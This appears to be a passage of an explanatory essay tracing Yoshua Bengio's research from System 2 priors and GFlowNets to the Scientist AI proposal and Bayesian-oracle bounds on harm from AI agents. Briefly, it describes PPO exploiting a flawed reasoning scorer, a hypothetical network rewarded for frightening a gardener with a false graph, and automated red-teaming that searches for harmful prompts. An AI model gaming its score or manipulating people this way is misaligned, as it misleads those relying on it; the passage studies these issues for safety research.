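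Goyal and Bengio proposed about half a dozen assumptions. The variables in deliberate thought mostly have names, and often act as causes or effects. Changes are local enough to describe in a sentence. Each rule involves few variables but applies to many cases, so "a hungry person looks for food" holds for John and for anyone else. Explanations need only short chains of causes. Goyal and Bengio expected such assumptions to help a system learn from few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations, but left open how to build them all into one system.

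They did not expect that all knowledge could be put into words. They described words as "mostly pointers to knowledge which belongs to system 1". For example, a cyclist can name and reason about riding a bike without being able to explain how to stay upright. Even imagining and planning rely on System 1 to suggest candidate solutions, because there are far too many possibilities for anyone to examine.

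### Reasoning without the extra structure

Goyal and Bengio wrote that more data and computing power were "important but insufficient" without further assumptions of this kind. This has held up badly as a forecast of what networks could learn to do, since large language models have become strong reasoners without explicit causal variables or sparse factor graphs. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* attributes much of the recent gain to reinforcement learning, which in its basic form rewards a model for correct answers. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the reward for reasoning depended on the final answer, not the steps.

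Language models share some of the proposed structure. Attention, which Bengio helped to introduce for machine translation in 2014, is at the core of most of them, and they reason in words, step by step. But they learned to reason this way from text and rewards, without anyone building in a separate System 2. Goyal and Bengio had allowed for this outcome. They describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise", which more real data can replace, and their conclusion lists scaling as another possible route to human-level cognition. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that the argument about scale continues.

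In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu concede that scaling "seems to work really well" and warn against building in knowledge at the expense of scaling. But they object that large models still make factual errors, behave unpredictably and don't think as humans do, which makes them hard to trust.

This reply shifts the question from what models can do to whether people can rely on them, and the success of language models is weaker evidence on that question. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require its written steps to be true, or to be the steps that produced the answer. But the reply is incomplete, because errors can become rarer as models improve, and a system can be reliable without thinking like a human, as a pocket calculator is. To support their case, Bengio and Hu need evidence that systems with explicit hypotheses make fewer errors, or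 errors that are easier to catch. The experiments on adaptation speed don't provide it, because they measured how fast a model learns, not whether anyone could check its reasoning.

### Continuity at the time and in hindsight

Bengio connected disentangled features to verbal concepts and causes in his writing at the time. *The Consciousness Prior* describes its prior as another tool for the disentangling that the 2012 review had called for. The 2019 paper on adaptation speed cites both and accepts Locatello and colleagues' point that disentangling needs assumptions. In the abstract of his keynote that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Bengio described System 2 as a way to reach the "old deep learning goal" of abstract representations. In the abstract of his 2020 talk *Priors for Semantic Variables*, he wrote that the variables captured in language often have a causal role.

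Bengio and colleagues also keep the System 1 and System 2 analogy in the Scientist AI design. Their 2026 paper compares the network's direct answers to System 1 and compares the Explainer, which proposes statements for the network to evaluate, to System 2.

The link to safety came later, as the papers from 2017 to 2022 argue mainly for faster learning and better performance in new situations, not for control over powerful AI. They also give a large role to agents, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The learner in *The Consciousness Prior* has goals and earns rewards. In Microsoft's abstract of the talk *From Deep Learning of Disentangled Representations to Higher-level Cognition*, Bengio proposes that an agent could discover separate factors by learning to control each one while leaving the others mostly unchanged. Goyal and Bengio suggest that a learner may have to act in its environment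 to discover the causal structure that humans understand. If so, a predictor without goals needs another source of interventions, such as records of experiments people have run.

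## 2021–2025: GFlowNets, a way to sample explanations in proportion to their probability

Bengio's 2019 method stored a separate probability for each causal arrow, so it could not represent beliefs about how the arrows depend on one another. Assigning a probability to each whole causal graph can represent any such belief, but with more than a few variables there are too many graphs to list. From 2021, Bengio and others at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, developed a way to avoid listing them. They train a neural network to build graphs at random, so that a graph with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. They call this kind of model a generative flow network, or GFlowNet.

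### Sampling in proportion to a score

The method began with drug discovery. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio (2021), wanted to propose batches of molecules for laboratory tests. A computer model scored each molecule by how well it should bind to a target protein. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible, tended to settle on one or very few high-scoring molecules. But the score only roughly predicts laboratory results, and a batch of near-copies may all fail together. The researchers instead trained a network to produce each molecule with a probability proportional to its score. A molecule with a score of 6 should then come up three times as often as one with a score of 2.

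Explanations fit the same scheme because Bayes' rule also starts by giving each hypothesis a score, which is its prior multiplied by its likelihood (the probability it gives to the data). Each score is easy to compute, but the rule then divides by the sum of all the scores, which is impractical to compute when there are billions of hypotheses. A network that generates hypotheses with probability proportional to their scores samples from the posterior without computing that sum.

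Statisticians already had a tool for this, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from one hypothesis and keeps making small random changes, so that it spends more time on hypotheses with high scores. Jain, Deleu and colleagues explain its main weakness in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023). Good explanations may form small clusters, or modes, that are far apart with only bad explanations between them, and MCMC can take exponentially long to get from one to the next. A GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, and its network can learn from earlier samples where other good explanations are likely to be. Most of the search happens during training, and generating a sample afterwards takes little compute, so this is a form of amortized inference.

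### Flows through a small graph

Suppose there are three variables, rain (A), wet grass (B) and a slippery path (C), and only two possible arrows, A→B and B→C. This gives four possible graphs. Suppose their scores are 1 for no arrows, 2 for A→B only, 1 for B→C only and 6 for both. The scores add up to 10, which researchers write as Z.

The graph starts with no arrows, and each step either adds one or ends the process. Emmanuel Bengio and his co-authors compare this to water flowing through pipes. All the water enters at the empty graph, and each graph has a drain that must release an amount of water equal to the graph's score. Everywhere else, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out.

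The 6 units that drain from the graph with both arrows can reach it by two routes, depending on which arrow was added first. The backward policy determines how much flow takes each route by giving, for any unfinished or finished graph, the probability that each of its arrows was added last. If the two arrows are equally likely to have been added last, 3 units arrive through "A→B only" and 3 through "B→C only". Another 2 units drain from "A→B only", so 5 pass through it in total. Another 1 drains from "B→C only", so 4 pass through it. The empty graph passes on these 9 units and drains 1, so its total flow is 10.

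The forward policy, which builds the graphs, follows from the flows. The probability of each step is its share of the water:

| Graph so far | Score | Flow | Probability of stopping | Probability of adding an arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 for A→B, 0.4 for B→C |
| A→B only | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 for B→C |
| B→C only | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 for A→B |
| Both arrows | 6 | 6 | 1 | none left to add |

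The network therefore builds the full graph with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is its score divided by Z. The other graphs have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which also match their scores divided by Z. A different backward policy gives different flows but the same probabilities. If B→C always counts as the last arrow added, all 6 units pass through "A→B only", whose flow rises to 8, and the full graph still has a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

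This bookkeeping is necessary because two routes lead to the full graph. A simpler method that treated each building order as leading to a separate graph would count the full graph's score twice and produce it 12 times out of 16, or 75% of the time. A graph with ten arrows can be built in more than 3.6 million orders, so such a method would hardly ever produce a small graph. Emmanuel Bengio and his co-authors proved that the bias takes this form. The same problem affects molecules, which chemists can also assemble in many orders.

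The samples show how uncertain a conclusion is, which the single best graph can't. Rain makes the path slippery only if both arrows exist, and the probability of that is 60%. Someone who kept only the best graph would be certain that rain makes the path slippery. The samples also preserve the dependence between the arrows. A→B appears in 80% of graphs and B→C in 70%. A method with a separate probability for each arrow would multiply those figures and get 56% for both, which is slightly too low.

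### Training by trajectory balance

For a real problem nobody can work out the flows by hand, because there are too many partly built objects. A neural network has to estimate the forward probabilities, and Z becomes one more number to learn. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, found a condition that training can check on one path at a time, from the empty object to a finished one:

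Z × the forward probabilities along the path = score × the backward probabilities along the path

For the path that adds A→B, then B→C, and then stops, the left side is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 3, and the right side is 6 × 0.5 × 1 = 3. On the right side, the 0.5 is the probability that B→C came last, and the 1 is there because A→B must then have come first.

The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, which is zero when the two sides are equal. Suppose an untrained network has the right Z but gives every available step the same probability, one third at the start and one half after that. The left side is then 10 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 1.7, instead of 3. The loss is about 0.35, and gradient descent reduces it by making both steps on this path more probable.

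Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the trajectory balance loss is zero on every path, the network samples each object in exact proportion to its score. Once the backward policy is fixed, only one forward policy reaches this minimum. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses this property to propose a variant, guided trajectory balance, that gives researchers more control over how the flow divides among the paths. Trajectory balance corrects the whole path at once. Earlier losses compared the flows one step at a time, so, as *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains, an error in a finished object's score takes many updates to reach the early steps that led to it.

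Training can use random paths or paths left over from earlier in training, as well as those from the current network. This makes it easier to explore, but every possible path must have some chance of appearing, and that condition turns out to be the hardest to meet.

### Posteriors over causal graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, turned the method into Bayesian inference through their choice of score:

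score of a graph = prior probability of the graph × probability of the data if the graph is right

By Bayes' rule, this score divided by Z is the graph's posterior probability. The second factor averages over the possible strengths of each arrow's effect rather than assuming one. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), points out that causal graphs suit GFlowNets well because a network can build a graph one arrow at a time. The network never adds an arrow that would close a loop. The logarithm of the score is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable's direct causes. Adding an arrow into B changes only B's term, so comparing two graphs that differ by one arrow takes little computation.

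Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to score every one and compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 observations from a random five-variable model, trained a GFlowNet on them, and compared its probabilities for each arrow and indirect causal path with the exact ones. They repeated the experiment with 20 models, and the two sets of probabilities correlated strongly. This is direct evidence that a GFlowNet can learn a Bayesian posterior, though the test used problems small enough to solve without one.

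With 20 variables there are too many possible graphs to list, so the researchers compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. The GFlowNet did about as well as the other methods. It was still competitive at 50 variables, but its results varied more, which the researchers attributed partly to the network not fitting the balance conditions closely. This comparison doesn't measure how close the samples are to the posterior, because with only 100 observations even the exact posterior should give considerable weight to wrong graphs.

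Results on real data were much weaker. Deleu and colleagues used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in individual immune cells, for which biologists have a reference graph with 17 arrows. Graphs sampled by their GFlowNet needed an average of 22.9 changes to match the reference graph, compared with 18.1 to 23.3 for six other methods. All seven methods did worse by this measure than a graph with no arrows, which would need only 17 changes. Deleu and colleagues warn that the reference graph may be incomplete, but the result gives little reason to trust the arrows in the sampled graphs.

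Measurements without interventions often fit both directions of an arrow equally well, as with rain and umbrellas. The score Deleu and colleagues used for continuous data gives these equivalent graphs equal posterior probability, so a good sampler should produce both. The GFlowNet produced different versions of equivalent graphs, while a rival method, BCD Nets, returned only two distinct graphs in 1,000 samples.

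A second test on the protein data included interventions and used 5,400 measurements from nine experimental conditions. Other researchers had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow for this dataset, but not the full distribution over graphs. The test measured how often an arrow in the reference graph got a higher probability than an arrow outside it, with guessing scoring 0.5.

| Method | Score |
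|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.816 |
| GFlowNet | 0.700 |
| MCMC | 0.665 |

The interventions improved the GFlowNet's score, which had been only 0.541 on the earlier measurements. But the GFlowNet's advantage over guessing was still less than two-thirds of the exact posterior's.

More data can make training harder. When there is a lot of evidence, adding one arrow may change a graph's score a lot, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. Shrinking the scores would make them easier to fit, but would also change the posterior. Deleu and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases with limited data, where uncertainty about the graph matters most. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) extends the method to cover the mechanisms behind the arrows as well.

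People can read the sampled graphs because the researchers started with named proteins. The GFlowNet didn't have to find its variables in raw data, the problem that had occupied Bengio for the previous decade. The network that chooses the arrows is as opaque as any other, but anyone can recompute the score of a graph it has produced and compare it with another graph's score without trusting the network. This check is a benefit of explicit hypotheses, but it covers only the hypotheses that the network produces.

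### Chains of words between a question and an answer

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, a paper that Bengio also co-wrote, replaced the arrows with words. Suppose a story begins with a hungry cat and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry. "She ate a mouse" would fit in the middle. A language model writes from left to right, so it normally chooses the middle without seeing the end. To find middles that fit both, it would have to sample from this posterior:

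probability of a middle, given the beginning and end = probability of the whole text ÷ the sum of that probability over all possible middles

A language model can easily compute the numerator of this fraction for any one middle, but the denominator has too many terms to add up. Hu and colleagues used the numerator as the score and fine-tuned a copy of the language model with a GFlowNet loss until it wrote each middle with probability proportional to its score. Text written from left to right can be built in only one order, so the backward probabilities are all 1 and drop out of the loss.

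The same scheme applies to reasoning, where the beginning is a question, the end is its answer, and the latent variable is the chain of reasoning between them. After training, the model can write chains for new questions without seeing their answers.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how this differs from rewarding good outputs. They asked GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers between 0 and 100, and it strongly favoured some of them. They then trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, giving every valid number the same reward. The model learned to give valid numbers, but its choices stayed just as uneven, because switching from one valid number to another didn't raise the reward. GFlowNet training made the model choose the numbers almost equally often. The KL divergence, which measures the distance from the target distribution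 and is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

In another test, the model labelled sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. It wrote ten possible reasons for each sentence, gave an answer after each reason, and took a majority vote, which is a rough form of averaging over hypotheses. With 10 labelled examples, it was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%. GFlowNet fine-tuning also did better than prompting or supervised fine-tuning at filling in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories.

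The largest gains came in arithmetic. The model had to solve additions and subtractions with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the steps. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, all with three or four numbers. These are the percentages of correct answers on new problems:

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
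| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO found high-scoring chains that weren't valid calculator steps. The scores came from a language model that could not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad, and PPO exploited its mistakes. The GFlowNet used the same flawed scores but depended less on any one mistake because it spread its samples over many chains. GPT-J is a very weak model by current standards, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

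The experiment can give a popular misconception a high score, which is an important limitation for Bengio's later purposes. It scores a text by the probability that a language model would write it, whereas Deleu and colleagues score a causal graph by how well it explains observations. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and that it doesn't address false statements or badly calibrated probabilities.

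They also did not test whether the chains are faithful. The model that gives the answer receives the question as well as the chain, so it could in principle answer without using the chain. Their ethics statement lists the interpretability of reasoning as an area that might benefit, but their experiments measure accuracy, likelihood and variety.

### Descendants in the training of reasoning models

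By 2025, other researchers were using trajectory balance to train larger language models. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning in mathematics and code, aiming for more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to make a model repeat one successful style of solution. The paper compared FlowRL with two widely used algorithms, PPO and GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, though PPO did better on two of the six. With a 7-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, at 35.6% against 32.0% for PPO and 32.5% for GRPO. A language model acting as judge gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's.

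To make the method work at this scale, Zhu and colleagues had to depart from the theory. The loss adds up a logarithm for each token, or piece of a word, and solutions could run to 8,000 tokens. This made training unstable, so they divided the sum by the solution's length. But at zero loss, a solution's weight now depends on its length as well as its reward, so the model no longer samples in proportion to the original score. The score also rises very steeply with reward. One extra unit of their adjusted reward multiplies it by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so nearly all the variety is among answers that count as correct.

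Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, including Bengio, aimed mainly to speed up training in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025). Because trajectory balance can learn from old samples, some processors can keep generating answers while another trains the model, and neither has to wait. On grade-school mathematics, this was nearly 50 times faster than the only competing method with comparable accuracy. Relying more on old samples still made the model worse in a test on summarizing Reddit posts. Its win rate was 82% when half of its training batches favoured the newest samples, and 67% when only 40% did.

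One of their three tasks was red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another produce harmful answers, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The attacks need to be varied because many versions of the same attack expose the same weakness. The new method was about seven times faster than an earlier GFlowNet, but with GPT-2 as the attacker, its attacks were less varied than the earlier one's, even with 64 processors instead of one.

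Red-teaming is a real use in safety, but it doesn't depend on explanations or beliefs about the world. The other tasks in these two papers improve performance or make a model's answers more appealing to people. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their training as Bayesian inference, which is formally correct. The original language model serves as the prior, and an exponential of the reward serves as the likelihood. In red-teaming, the reward comes from a classifier that detects toxic text, so the "posterior" is a distribution over effective attacks and doesn't represent beliefs about what is true.

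### The link to reinforcement learning

GFlowNet papers borrow the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, with policies, actions and rewards, but originally presented the method as different in kind. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that the difference is smaller than it looked. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning gives a system its usual reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. For a fixed backward policy, Tiapkin and colleagues proved that this is exactly what a GFlowNet does, provided that the bonus has a strength of 1 and the rewards are as follows:

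reward for each building step = log of the step's backward probability

reward for stopping = log of the finished object's score

The rain example shows why. When the graph contains only A→B, stopping earns log 2. Adding B→C earns log ½, and stopping after that earns log 6, for a total of log 3. With the randomness bonus, the best policy chooses each option in proportion to the exponential of its value, so the odds are 2 to 3, matching the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 in the table of flows. Without the bonus, the best policy would always build the full graph.

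Researchers had believed that GFlowNet training and reinforcement learning matched only if there was a single way to build each object. Tiapkin and colleagues note that reinforcement learning did badly in earlier experiments that left out the rewards for intermediate steps and used a weaker or changing bonus. When both were corrected, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm was competitive with GFlowNet training and sometimes faster.

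In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024), Deleu, Bengio and others found the same correspondence. On test problems with six variables of five values each, trajectory balance performed about as well as path consistency learning, an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also links GFlowNets to ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no such bonus, through the basic task of calculating how much reward a random policy would earn.

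Training a system with a GFlowNet loss therefore does not make it free of goals. The same loss could also train an agent that acts in the world, and it would make that agent's choices more varied but not harmless.

### Where the score comes from

Whether training encourages a network to influence the world depends on how the network is scored. In the work on causal graphs, the score of the arrow from rain to wet grass depends only on the prior and a fixed table of past measurements. The network's "actions" add arrows to a graph inside a computer, and it can't raise its score by changing what anyone believes or does.

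Suppose someone shows each graph to a gardener and rewards the network if the path is less slippery a month later. The network might earn this reward with an accurate graph that helps the gardener fix the drainage, or with a false one that frightens the gardener into digging up the path. Trajectory balance would train the network to sample both graphs in proportion to their rewards, although the gardener's reaction gives no evidence about whether a graph is right.

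Many real scores fall between these cases. Bartoldson and colleagues trained some of their models on a reward model of human preferences. Such a score doesn't depend on what happens after deployment, but a false answer that people like can score higher than a true one they don't. Jain and colleagues propose a loop for scientific discovery in which a GFlowNet models the data, helps choose the next experiment, and then learns from the result. Each round of training can use a fixed dataset, but the network's earlier outputs affect what that dataset contains. To train a predictor that isn't rewarded for influencing outcomes, a designer has to control how the data are produced as well as how the score is calculated.

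### Missing explanations

A GFlowNet's loss can be close to zero even if it misses most of the probability. Suppose the network in the rain example almost never adds B→C. It stops immediately one time in three, adds A→B and then stops two times in three, and has learned a Z of 3. Trajectory balance compares 3 × 1/3 with a score of 1 for the empty graph, and 3 × 2/3 with a score of 2 for the graph with A→B. Both match, but the two graphs the network leaves out hold 70% of the posterior, and its own samples don't reveal that they are missing.

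The proof of correct sampling still holds, since it requires zero loss on every path. Researchers try to meet this condition by mixing random steps and old samples into training. This would quickly uncover the missing graphs here, but in a space with billions of billions of graphs, random steps may never reach a small cluster of good ones. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives that the number of training paths needed for a given accuracy grows with the mismatch between the paths sampled in training and the target distribution. Halving the error takes about four times as many paths. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the average loss to the error in the final distribution, but an average over the paths sampled in this example would still leave out those that lead to the missing graphs.

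Researchers can measure the final distribution directly only for small problems. Tiapkin and colleagues did so on small artificial grids. Their molecule task had about 10¹⁶ states, so they instead checked whether molecules with higher scores also had higher probabilities, and counted how many distinct good molecules the network found. For strings of 120 bits, they could only estimate the probability of producing each string, because there were too many ways to build it.

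These substitutes can miss serious errors. Suppose a network samples the four rain graphs in proportion to the squares of their scores. It finds every explanation, and the logarithms of its probabilities correlate perfectly with the logarithms of the scores, which is the measure used for the molecules. But it is badly overconfident in the full graph, which it samples 86% of the time (36 out of 42) instead of 60%.

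Omissions matter most when the missing explanation is unlikely but predicts something terrible, which makes them relevant to the bounds on harm that Bengio later proposed. In the earlier coin example for Bayes' rule, a sampler that never produced the fair coin would have given an accident risk about a quarter of the average over all explanations, and its training loss could still have been close to zero.

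## 2023–2024: Bayesian hypotheses become a safety proposal

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested it was still far from the System 2 reasoning he had been trying to build into neural networks. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and GPT-4 was then clearly better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, its developers had mostly added computing power and data, not the extra ingredients his own papers had called for.

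Bengio's own research added to his worry. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. The timing is consistent with his GFlowNet work. If scale alone had achieved so much and his method could provide some of the missing reasoning ability, human-level AI might be only years away.

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes Bengio's reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. During those months he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had already read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about losing control of superhuman AI, but had thought the danger was far in the future. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio calls this motivated reasoning, which let him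 keep doing work he loved.

These are recollections, but his blog posts from 2023 show the change as it happened.

### From better reasoning to an AI scientist

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, published shortly before May 2023, Bengio and Hu divide reasoning into knowledge and inference, which means working out answers from that knowledge. Knowledge belongs in a world model, which should be compact because a large model can memorize a limited set of observations. Inference benefits from a very large network. The world model can check as many practice answers as the computing budget allows, so the inference network can be huge without overfitting. In a language model, one network does both jobs, and Bengio and Hu suspect that its knowledge is more complicated than the data justify.

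Nearly every part of this plan came from Bengio's earlier work. The world model would combine a few reusable concepts at a time, as in *The Consciousness Prior*, and represent causes. GFlowNets would train the inference network and sample from the posterior over world models. Bengio and Hu wanted more reliable reasoning, and they mention unsafe decisions only as one result of trusting a single world model. They had no objection to goals, and they list among the advantages of causal knowledge that it helps people decide how to intervene in the world to get what they want.

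In *AI Scientists*, first published on 7 May 2023, Bengio used the same methods in a proposal for safer AI. An AI modelled on an ideal scientist would infer theories from data and answer questions by averaging over them. He cited the GFlowNet experiments on causal graphs as evidence that neural networks could approximate this. He added the restriction that the system would not act in the world or be trained to achieve anything there, so people could benefit from it without first solving the problem of giving an AI the right goals. He also suggested banning powerful autonomous AI systems unless their developers could prove them safe.

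He later revised the post and changed which parts of the system he considered safe. The original text, much of which *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* reproduces, treats both modelling the data and answering questions about it as safe. In the revised version, only the network that generates theories is the AI Scientist. Bengio calls the second network, which answers questions, the AI Agent, because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. The revision also gives the system a new role as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action would cause major harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a tiny threshold chosen by people.

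Bengio discusses readable theories only briefly in the post. In the revised version, he writes that it may be possible to make the AI express its theories in language people understand, in pieces the size of scientific papers. He values this because such papers could advance medicine or climate science, and he doesn't mention using them to check the AI.

*Annotated reply* objects that the proposal resembles older ones for "tool AI" and "oracle AI", and that people with bad intentions could still do great harm with such a system. Bengio's post concedes much of this by describing a political problem that technical guidelines can't solve. The risk of misuse is a serious objection to relying on the proposal alone, but it applies to any powerful predictor and doesn't imply that the predictor would develop its own goals.

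### Letting any plausible theory block an action

In February 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposed a stricter rule than averaging. The AI should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm. A theory is plausible if it still has a high probability after the data have ruled out its competitors. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones, and a thorough search finds no plausible theory that predicts major harm, then the correct theory doesn't predict it either and the action is safe.

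To keep the correct theory on the list, Bengio would allow any computer program as a hypothesis, again preferring shorter ones. He also considers mistakes by the neural network that approximates the posterior. More training can fix slightly wrong probabilities, and including a bad theory only makes the AI too cautious. The serious danger is that the network never produces some plausible theory, the same problem that GFlowNet training can leave undetected.

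Readability has a safety role here that it lacked in the 2023 posts. Bengio proposes training the AI to generate hypotheses that it can translate into natural language and back with little loss. The AI could then translate published theories into its own language, and developers could check that it gives each one proper consideration. If it does, the AI would predict any harm that a person could have predicted from a published theory that fits the data, and it would miss only theories that people had also missed.

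People can compare readable hypotheses with a list of scientific theories, which they couldn't do with a collection of unlabelled numbers. But even when a theory is on the list, someone still has to work out what it implies. For example, a textbook can describe a dangerous reaction between two chemicals without anyone noticing that a new cleaning product combines them.

Bengio also expects the preference for short hypotheses to favor human theories, because the AI can cite a published theory instead of writing it out. Picking one paper out of a million takes about 20 bits. If each extra bit halves the prior, a new theory that takes 200 bits to write starts out 2¹⁸⁰ times less probable than a cited one. This preference makes the AI's theories easier for people to understand, but it also lowers the prior of any new theory needed to predict a new kind of danger.

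### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into theorems. They consider a set of competing theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the correct one, whereas relying on the most pessimistic theory would never underestimate the danger. Theories that are implausible given the data should get less weight.

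Suppose an AI in a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and three theories about the plant remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, or about 3.3%. The paper's first rule instead uses the chance of harm under the theory with the largest number in that column, called the cautious theory. Here that is C, so the estimate is 60%.

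The justification for this rule assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated tosses of the same coin. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories on the list make identical predictions. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is larger than any other. After that point, two inequalities hold:

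posterior of true theory × harm under cautious theory
≥ posterior of cautious theory × harm under cautious theory
≥ posterior of true theory × harm under true theory

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the largest posterior, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Dividing the first and last lines by the true theory's posterior shows that the real chance of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate.

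However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes, and the rule can fail badly before then. Suppose the chance of harm under theory A were 5%. A's product would be 0.035, larger than C's 0.030, so the rule would give 5%. If C is true, the real chance is 60%. The rule would even be less cautious than the plain average, which is 6.75%.

### When the data depend on what the AI does

An AI that acts affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent. The true theory may then never take the lead. But Bengio and colleagues prove that its posterior is unlikely to fall very far:

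with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ × its prior

Here δ (delta) is the chance of failure someone is willing to accept. The proof uses 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, a number that does not rise on average as data arrive. The paper compares it to a stock whose price does not rise on average. The chance that such a stock ever reaches ten times its starting price is at most one in ten, since otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying it and waiting to sell at that price.

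If the three theories about the valve started out equally probable, the true theory's posterior has at least a 90% chance of never falling below 0.1 × 1/3, or about 3.3%. Theory C, at 5%, is still above that level, so the AI can't dismiss it.

The resulting bound is the largest product in the table divided by δ times the true theory's prior. For the valve, that is 0.03 ÷ 0.033, or 90%. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 95% doubles the bound to 180%, which is useless.

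For a better bound, theories are ranked by posterior probability, and a theory is kept only if its posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action considered, provided that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior.

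With α at 0.03, all three theories stay, and the bound is 60% with about 91% confidence. With α at 0.1, theory C drops out because 0.05 is less than 0.1. The bound is then B's 1%, the highest remaining estimate, but the confidence is only about 70%. The same evidence can therefore give a bound of 1% or 60%, depending on how much risk of a failed guarantee someone accepts.

The dependence on the prior is a serious difficulty for Bengio's plan to include every computer program as a hypothesis. Including them all makes it more likely that the true theory is among them, but that theory's prior could be tiny. If it takes 200 bits to write down, α has to be smaller than 1 in 2²⁰⁰, and the AI would have to consider almost any strange theory that the data had not practically ruled out.

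If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior may never settle. The paper's appendix gives an example in which a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands tails 80% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds for the first theory by four, so a lead of five heads makes it 1,024 times as probable as the second. Chance will eventually produce an equally large lead for tails. If the tosses continued forever, a Bayesian reasoner would switch between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other infinitely many times.

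### The price of caution

Suppose the plant's operators accept risks of up to 5%. The AI could then open the valve under the average estimate of 3.3%, but not under the cautious estimate of 60%. If the posteriors are accurate, theory C is true in about five of every 100 situations like this one. Opening the valve in all 100 would cause about 3.3 accidents, three of them in those five cases. The cautious rule prevents these accidents, but it also blocks about 95 actions whose real risk was 1% or less. That trade-off is reasonable if an accident would kill people, but not if it would spill some water.

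More data doesn't always reduce the number of harmless actions the rule blocks. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the AI, but they don't establish a limit on how much useful activity the rule would prevent.

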